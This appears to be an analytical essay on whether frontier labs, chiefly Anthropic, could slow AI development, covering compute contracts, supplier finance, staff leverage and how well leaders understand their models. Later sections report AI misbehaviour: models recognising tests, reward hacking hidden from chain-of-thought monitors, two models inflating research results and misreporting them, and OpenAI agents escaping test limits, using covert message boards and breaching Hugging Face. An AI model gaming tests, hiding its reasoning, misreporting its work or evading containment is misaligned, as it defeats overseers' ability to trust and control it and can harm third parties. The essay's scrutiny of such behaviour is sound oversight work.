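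The $900.9 billion includes leases. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that, at the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In October, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. The figure may be higher because Anthropic signed more leases over the summer. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so other companies own nearly all the chips and buildings it uses. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so Anthropic will have to keep leasing new chips to use all that power.

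About $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total covers deals that a party can still end, or that depend on a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are much harder to end. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum bills at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic must pay for the capacity as the suppliers deliver it, even if it doesn't use it. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*), so deciding to train fewer models would not release it from these payments.

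Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

### What the bills do to the freedom to slow down

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year if it stopped growing. That is slightly less than the commitments due in the next 12 months and well short of their average of at least $106 billion a year through the end of 2030. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

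Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and Zinner puts the net proceeds of its November share sales at about $117 billion. If a long slowdown cut its revenue by a third, Anthropic would take in $45 billion a year against commitments of $106 billion. The money would cover that $61 billion annual gap for about four years, or less once Anthropic had paid its staff. The bills are therefore a serious obstacle to slowing down indefinitely, but Anthropic could afford to release its next model late.

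A short pause in training might save money. Anthropic would go on selling its existing models and could use the idle compute to serve customers, so it could buy less compute on short-term contracts. It bought $5.0 billion of compute that way in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under long-term contracts, and this was a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. It could lose revenue later if rivals release better models and customers who pay by use switch to them.

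The largest technology companies can fund AI from their other businesses. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the five biggest in the United States spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion together this year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses generate, but their advertising revenue doesn't depend on having the best model. They could probably afford a long pause in AI development more easily than a company that sells little besides AI.

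### Suppliers that invest and lend

Seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares alongside its public offering: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Broadcom's investment shows how money can flow from a supplier to its customer and back.

Broadcom helps Google design its AI chips. A financing company bought some of those chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's Broadcom equipment leases at $161.2 billion. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover rent it doesn't want to pay in cash, at 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead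 of collecting (Rijo). In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic can spend that money on compute, so some of it may return to Broadcom as rent.

The arrangement pays for chips that Anthropic uses, but it increases the financial risk to both companies. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might lose the rent, the loans and the value of its shares, and have to honour its guarantee. Broadcom would therefore be reluctant to enforce its legal rights.

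Google's position is more awkward because it also competes with Anthropic. In March it agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that included revenue targets. It bought another $10 billion in November, which leaves $10 billion on offer. Google can defer money tied to the revenue targets, so a lab that gave up sales for safety could lose this money just when it needed it. Amazon has offered $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for compute capacity. Both offers reward growth but give neither company a say over releases. They are small compared with the cash Anthropic now holds, but similar terms would affect a younger lab with less money much more. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contract rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

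The cloud companies could also put their own AI projects first when capacity is short, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds that they may learn enough about Anthropic's plans to shape their own. A company that rents out data centres can see roughly how much compute each customer uses, so it could also help confirm that a lab had kept a promise to slow down. Other labs would have reason to distrust that evidence if it came only from a competitor.

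### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, the owner of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*). The two companies have since enlarged the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen this month. Anthropic expects to pay up to $120.5 billion in total by the time the agreements end in 2029.

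Either company can end the agreements much sooner. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that each can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other. Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily pass the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Musk could therefore be training Grok, xAI's model, on chips that Anthropic had been renting by early April 2027.

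Losing the $5.0 billion of short-term compute would matter to Anthropic, because it made up about half of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic did not name the seller, but SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, so Musk has good reason not to cut it off unless he has another buyer.

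The exit clause also benefits Anthropic. If the company wanted to slow down, this contract, at about $37 billion a year, would be the easiest large expense to drop. Even if it doesn't slow down, Cape Fear Advisors expects it to give up this contract first, once cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

### Who could cut off whom

According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the most common AI chips, in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. These figures are old, and the first leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's, and has spent years on software that moves work between them. Nvidia could delay Anthropic's plans but probably couldn't stop the company. Google DeepMind is even less vulnerable, since its parent designs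 chips and runs a cloud business.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design different chips, but all rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make their most advanced ones. No other manufacturer could replace TSMC within a year or two. Three companies, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, make nearly all the fast memory the chips need, and all three invested in Anthropic in May.

| Supplier | What it could withhold from Anthropic | What might restrain it |
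|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rented compute, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Losing what is probably its largest customer |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Priority for new capacity; in Google's and Amazon's case, further finance | Long contracts and their own shares in Anthropic |
| Broadcom | Loans, and perhaps equipment if Anthropic stopped paying rent | Its guarantee, loans and shares |
| Nvidia | New chips, mostly through cloud companies | Anthropic's ability to use other chips |
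| TSMC | Manufacturing for nearly every chip designer | It sells to designers, so it can't easily single out a lab |

TSMC has the most power to stop frontier AI development, but it is also the least able to use that power selectively. Governments can direct some of it through export controls, but the company has no reason to refuse its best customers. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could slow every lab at once, regardless of how far their safety work had progressed.

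Lenders could have a similar effect. Several of Anthropic's providers must borrow before they can build, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site. If banks and bond investors stopped financing data centres, several labs would have to slow down, but the timing would depend on interest rates and lenders' confidence. The delay might still give safety researchers useful time.

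Outsiders can't fully trace who depends on whom. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined 18 ties between Anthropic and its partners and found only four that both sides disclosed by name in their filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for instance, but does not name Akamai in its prospectus.

### Engineers who can leave or object

Very few people know how to run a frontier training project. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, had 31 authors. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. Author lists leave out many people, such as those who build and run the data centres, but these teams are far smaller than the Manhattan Project's workforce. A lab can replace one of its engineers, but not most of them at once. OpenAI's directors faced that prospect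 in 2023, when most employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They outnumbered the OpenAI staff who helped bring Altman back, but they used a weaker form of pressure, because they worked for several companies and made no threats. If they were right about the competitive pressure on each lab, their restraint makes sense, because a walkout at one lab would mainly help the others. A walkout at all the labs would avoid that problem, but employees would have to organise it across rival companies.

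Two researchers at Anthropic acted as individuals. Jacob Coxon resigned over the race with OpenAI, so the company lost a researcher and a critic in its internal debates. Evan Hubinger voiced his doubts in public but stayed, so he can still see the evidence and argue with the people in charge. Anthropic deserves credit for letting him speak so openly, though it is much easier for a company to tolerate criticism than to act on it.

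Amodei published his call for a slowdown about six weeks after the letter. Staff opinion may have influenced him, since losing many of these people would seriously harm his company. But he gave other reasons in his essay, and the order of events doesn't prove that the letter changed his mind.

AI is likely to weaken the engineers' position. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose the experiments, review the code and judge the results, so the company could not dismiss most of its engineers. If a training run needs 200 engineers and half of them refuse to work on it, the run stops. If AI later lets 20 people do the same work, the managers need to find only 20 who are willing. They could offer each a $50 million bonus, for a total of $1 billion, which is about ten days' rent to SpaceX at the full rate. The other 180 engineers would then be unable to stop the run,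 though the 20 still could if they acted together.

Anthropic wants to go further in this direction. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, its business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. Its employees therefore probably have more leverage now than they will in a few years. They might do best to use it to secure rules that would remain in force after that leverage fades, such as a right for outside reviewers to see evidence of danger, rather than to delay one model.

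### How concentrated is the frontier?

Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (cited in Daly, 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*). Universities and governments therefore now build few of these models, though the figure does not measure how many companies share the work.

The market looks much more competitive when measured by the number of developers. The OECD found 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD also found that the number of developers whose models offer the best quality available at a given price has risen from 2 to 8 in three years. A model usually holds that position for only a few months. Some of the 8 developers qualify with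 cheap models that are well behind the frontier, so the count may overstate how many companies are at the frontier.

Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the leading labs have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger. A three-month gap would matter more if automated research sped up progress.

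These measures give different results because they cover different stages of the business. A new developer can rent compute, follow published methods and adapt an open-weight model, so many companies can offer a good model. Far fewer can pay for a training run that advances the frontier, and the supply of chips and data centres is even more concentrated. All 47 developers could be renting Nvidia's chips from the same three cloud companies. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because companies that operate at several of these stages can favour their own products.

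Which measure to use depends on the concern. A hospital choosing an AI system should care most about how many good models are on sale and how easily it could switch. Anyone asking who could cut off a lab's compute should look at the chip and cloud companies. The few labs that reach each new level first set the pace of the frontier. The number of developers behind them also matters, because these followers determine how long the delay lasts when a leading lab holds back a dangerous model. On present figures, that delay would probably be less than a year.

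## Whether leaders know what their systems can do

A chief executive with the votes, money and engineers to change a lab's direction still has to know when to change it. That requires knowing what a model can do, why it behaves as it does, and what its successor will be able to do. A person can know one of these without the others. For example, doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. This worked because the drug stayed the same, whereas labs replace their models every few months.

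Lab leaders seem to know a fair amount about what their models can do but rather little about why the models behave as they do. They have been better than most outsiders at predicting what the next models would be able to do.

### Why labs have to discover what they have built

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* contrasts AI with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody programs a language model to summarise a financial document. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training method, and training then adjusts billions of weights to reduce the model's errors. An ability can emerge because it reduces those errors, whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, a model that learns to find and repair software faults also learns much of what an attacker needs. The lab has no specification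 that lists these abilities, so it has to test for them.

Passing a test proves that a model can do the task, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the prompt may have been poor, a tool may have been missing or the time limit may have been too short. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, which is why elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, matters so much.

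Testers also miss abilities they haven't thought to look for. Many labs monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that can control this text when instructed to is harder to monitor. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at this, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

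Good tests also become less informative once a model passes nearly every task, because its score then shows only that its ability is above the top of the scale. The evaluator METR rates tasks by how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, if frontier models can complete two-hour tasks today, in a year they would reach the top of a test whose hardest tasks take people 16 hours.

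Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three specialists on a 200-hour task takes 600 hours, and a new model may be out by the time they finish. METR therefore had to estimate the length of some tasks in its November update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

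Work that needs judgement is especially hard to test because no program can mark it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The result suggests a weakness in the models, but gathering such evidence is slow when experts have to read every answer.

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, which could make it look safer or less capable than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as a separate topic in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

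### How better elicitation can reverse a release decision

Suppose a lab tests a new model on 50 hacking exercises and will release it without extra safeguards only if it solves fewer than 10. The model cannot solve 30 of the exercises, and whether it solves the other 20 depends on how the testers run it.

With basic tools and one attempt at each of the 20 exercises, the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each one, so it solves about 6. An engineer then notices that the testing software cuts the model off during long tasks. She fixes the fault, the chance rises to 45 per cent, and the model solves about 9. Then she allows ten attempts at each exercise. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.55^10, or about a quarter of 1 per cent, so the model solves practically all 20.

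| How the testers run the model | Exercises solved, out of 50 | Score | Decision under the 20 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools, one attempt | 6 | 12 per cent | Release |
| Better tools, one attempt | 9 | 18 per cent | Release |
| Better tools, ten attempts | 20 | 40 per cent | Hold back |

The weights are the same in every row. Which score should count depends on the attacker the lab has in mind. Someone probing a neglected server can try ten times with almost no risk, while someone attacking a well-guarded bank may set off an alarm on the first failure. Here, the choice of how many attempts to allow determines whether the public gets the model. A chief executive who sees only "18 per cent, below threshold" wouldn't know that anyone had made that choice.

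Real scores have changed by as much. Google DeepMind once gave a model one attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score for several attempts, it got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests using better methods of drawing out the model's abilities, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta was right that its model was not dangerous, but its test results were a bad reason to conclude that.

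Labs can allow for this by setting their thresholds low, so that a model triggers safeguards well before it reaches a dangerous level, but it is hard to know how low to set them. In the invented case, the best score was more than three times the first, and nobody could have known how large a margin to leave until the engineer had done her work.

### Whether evaluation reports support their conclusions

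In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing strong test results and then declaring their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company judged it to be below the threshold for high risk. Another OpenAI system solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. The company said its models could not do such challenges well enough to be dangerous, but never said what score it would consider dangerous.

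A high score on a biology knowledge test is compatible with low risk, as a lab can point out, because making a weapon takes much more than knowing biology. But this means that the lab could have learned much about the risk only from a low score. If a high score can't justify alarm, the lab needs other evidence for its conclusion, and it should publish that evidence or explain why it can't.

METR (2026) made a more detailed criticism after Anthropic gave it non-public material. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It based part of this argument on a survey of employees who used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research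 to a dangerous degree well before automating it completely.

Sample size matters here because the survey was meant to rule out a capability. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do their job, as many as 18 per cent of the whole staff might still say that it can, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The sample could easily miss a handful of people who have found a better way to use the model.

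METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other tests and several months of public use had turned up no sign of such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's leaders were therefore right about the model, but their report didn't show it. However, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear in a separate Anthropic report on the risk that the same model would sabotage the company's work.

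By autumn the question had become harder to answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews and on internal data about training, unreleased models and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check that part of the argument. Even insiders who saw everything did not settle the question. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

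Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The two labs may differ in how much their research has accelerated, or they may be using different standards. Because METR's range is so wide, a chief executive with a rule such as "slow down if AI doubles our pace" could not confidently say whether the condition had been met.

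### Why a model does what it does

Amodei is unusually frank for the head of a lab about how little developers understand. He writes that when a model summarises a document, they can't explain precisely why it chooses one word over another or occasionally makes a mistake. He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. His remark applies to a model's individual choices; developers do understand the training process, but they can't predict every detail of what it produces.

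It is hard to predict what a model will do in a new situation without knowing why it behaved well in earlier ones. A model might refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to avoid harm, or because the request resembles examples from its training. Nobody could tell which from tests that use similar requests, since the model would refuse either way. But if a user found an unfamiliar way to ask, a model that relied on the resemblance might comply.

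Interpretability researchers try to tell them apart by looking inside models. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that certain combinations of neurons, called features, correspond to concepts people can recognise. They identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of the total.

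Researchers can also trace how features work together. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce Austin. Observing that a feature is active shows only a correlation, so changing the feature and watching the result gives better evidence. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

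These methods have helped to find faults. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied the approach to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found internal patterns linked to recognising artificial test scenarios. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. This showed, more directly than ordinary testing could have, that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

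This is progress, but it is far from enough to show that a model is safe. Interpretability can confirm a suspicion or reveal something testers missed, but failing to find a dangerous tendency means little while most of the model remains unmapped. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reliably diagnose a model's problems. In 2025 he strongly expected the field to achieve this within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the earlier goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. That year is about to begin, and labs still learn of some serious misbehaviour only after it has happened.

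Reading the chain of thought takes less effort, and a lab can do it for millions of tasks, but it works only as long as the model writes down what matters. A developer can easily spoil this evidence. In a passage of its Gemini 4 Argon report that Cheng quotes, Google describes a training run in which it penalized the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

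During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring only those words would have thought that the penalty was working.

Together, these figures imply that unmentioned shortcuts rose about fourfold, which is worse than any one figure suggests. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so a reader of its reasoning would see a modest improvement, even though the unmentioned shortcuts had risen from about 11 to 46. This calculation is rough because Google inferred the amount of hacking from features of the solutions.

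The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run, after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely suppressed the mentions in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that a lab must leave alarming text alone, but training it away may remove the lab's best warning and lead it to believe that it has solved the problem.

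### What the next model will do

Before a big training run, developers can predict some things well. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Average error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. Developers find it much harder to predict which abilities a given fall in error will bring, and decisions about release depend on those abilities.

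Leaders of AI companies have nonetheless forecast progress better than most people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a listener who heard a leader say "in six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

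Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted the advance in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

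Todd blames part of his error on misreading percentages. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the score rise from 2 to 4 and expects another 2 points each interval will predict 12 per cent four intervals later, but if the doubling continues, the score will be 64 per cent.

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too sweeping, because forecasters who looked only a year ahead sometimes did well. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model reached 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 points too low. This is worrying because labs consider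 hacking ability when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Leaders' individual predictions have had mixed results. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The industry as a whole didn't reach that level on his schedule, but Anthropic had done so by September 2026 at the latest, which is at the outer limit of Todd's rule. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and he was right, as that year's results in mathematics showed. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years, but more than two and a half years later, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests.

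In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. This is one of his larger predictions, and it is still unresolved. The description no longer seems far-fetched in mathematics, but METR's results count against it in work that needs judgement. Because he wrote "could", a later arrival would not make his statement false.

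There are two explanations for the leaders' good record. One is that they see models that nobody else sees. METR's investigators found that Anthropic keeps forecasts of a future model's performance, and Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, while the change is plain in data from internal models. The other is that leaders have reasons to predict fast progress whatever they see, and anyone who always predicts it will have a good record when progress is fast. Eighteen months is too short to tell the two explanations apart. That would take a slowdown that some leaders predicted and others did not.

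Inside knowledge doesn't prevent surprises either. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A board member briefed every few months would have had even less reason to expect substantial acceleration than these people, who study the subject full-time.

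### Mistakes in the other direction

A lab has commercial reasons to exaggerate what its models can do. Investors pay for expected growth, customers want the best model, and talented researchers prefer to join the company that seems closest to a breakthrough. Its safety rules also give it a reason to understate their abilities, because a model below a danger threshold needs fewer safeguards and can go on sale sooner. The same executive may therefore overstate how useful a model is and understate how dangerous it is. These claims usually appear in separate documents, so few readers compare them.

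Honest people also misjudge AI's usefulness when they rely on their own impressions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source software projects they already knew. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster (Dubach 2026).

These were early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 affect developers, and they may even speed developers up. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but concluded in February 2026 that its data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026).

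Such refusals can hide a large benefit. If half of 100 developers save 40 per cent of their time with AI and the rest save nothing, the average saving is 20 per cent. But if 40 of the 50 who benefit decline to join an experiment, it will measure an average saving of less than 7 per cent among the remaining 60.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6 per cent across the new sample. The speed-up was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. So developers could partly predict where AI would help, even if their estimates were off. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from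 the study that said devs were actually slower*).

Now that the experiment is in trouble, people are relying on surveys of workers instead. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers in early 2026 say that AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. They may be right, and AI can add value without adding speed by letting people attempt work they would otherwise have skipped. But the 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt such answers, and METR cited its own earlier research on this problem when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey. An executive could better judge how much AI is speeding up the lab by looking at how quickly its models improve, as METR did in October, than by asking staff.

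AI systems can also mislead users about their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch gave each one 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. It then compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

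Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that didn't count, the figure was 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not fully match it.

Both models nevertheless produced write-ups that implied success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and reported the better results. If a useless method leaves the true score at 50, and chance typically moves a run by 2 points, the best of ten runs will come out at about 53. The models' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described borrowed ideas as if they were new. Owen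 and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

This was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago, so the finding that models failed to invent something may soon be out of date. Misleading write-ups could remain a problem for longer, because a more capable model can also write a more convincing account of a result that doesn't exist. Epoch's staff found the errors by checking the experiments themselves. A research manager with two hundred such write-ups probably wouldn't do that, and the leaders above her would then base decisions on results that nobody had checked.

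### Whether a research background helps

Some lab leaders were researchers first. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and worked on AI at Google before joining OpenAI, and Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience. Altman left university without a degree and came to AI through start-ups and investment. No good evidence shows that the former researchers understand their systems better than other leaders do. Todd scores company leaders as one group, so the scores don't separate the two. The group is also tiny, and its members choose which predictions to make and how vaguely to word them.

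The anecdotes are mixed. On the predictions above, Altman did better than Amodei, and Musk did worse than both. Deep knowledge of a field can make a person confident about its limits as well as its promise. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, said in early 2022 that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

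A fair comparison would put the same dated questions to every leader, ask for probabilities and publish the scores, as forecasting panels already do with experts. This would test only their forecasts, and spotting a weak evaluation is a separate skill. A former researcher may well be better at it, having seen how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. But a lawyer or a salesman can learn to ask about the number of attempts too, and even a good researcher can't ask about a result left out of the summary.

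## Whether warnings reach the people who decide

A warning sign is useful only if people notice it, understand it, and report it in time to someone who can act on it. The leading labs have had trouble with all three steps.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their internal tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August. The table combines that account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

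| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and reached the internet, both against the rules | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Responders traced it to the message board. On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board |
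| 8–12 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI's account records no response |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests |
| 19–21 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests, made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

Two groups of employees had come across the message board before the July outage, one only about a week earlier. Either could have told the leaders handling the outage that the problem was more than an overloaded service. With that knowledge, the leaders might have kept the tests off instead of restarting them.

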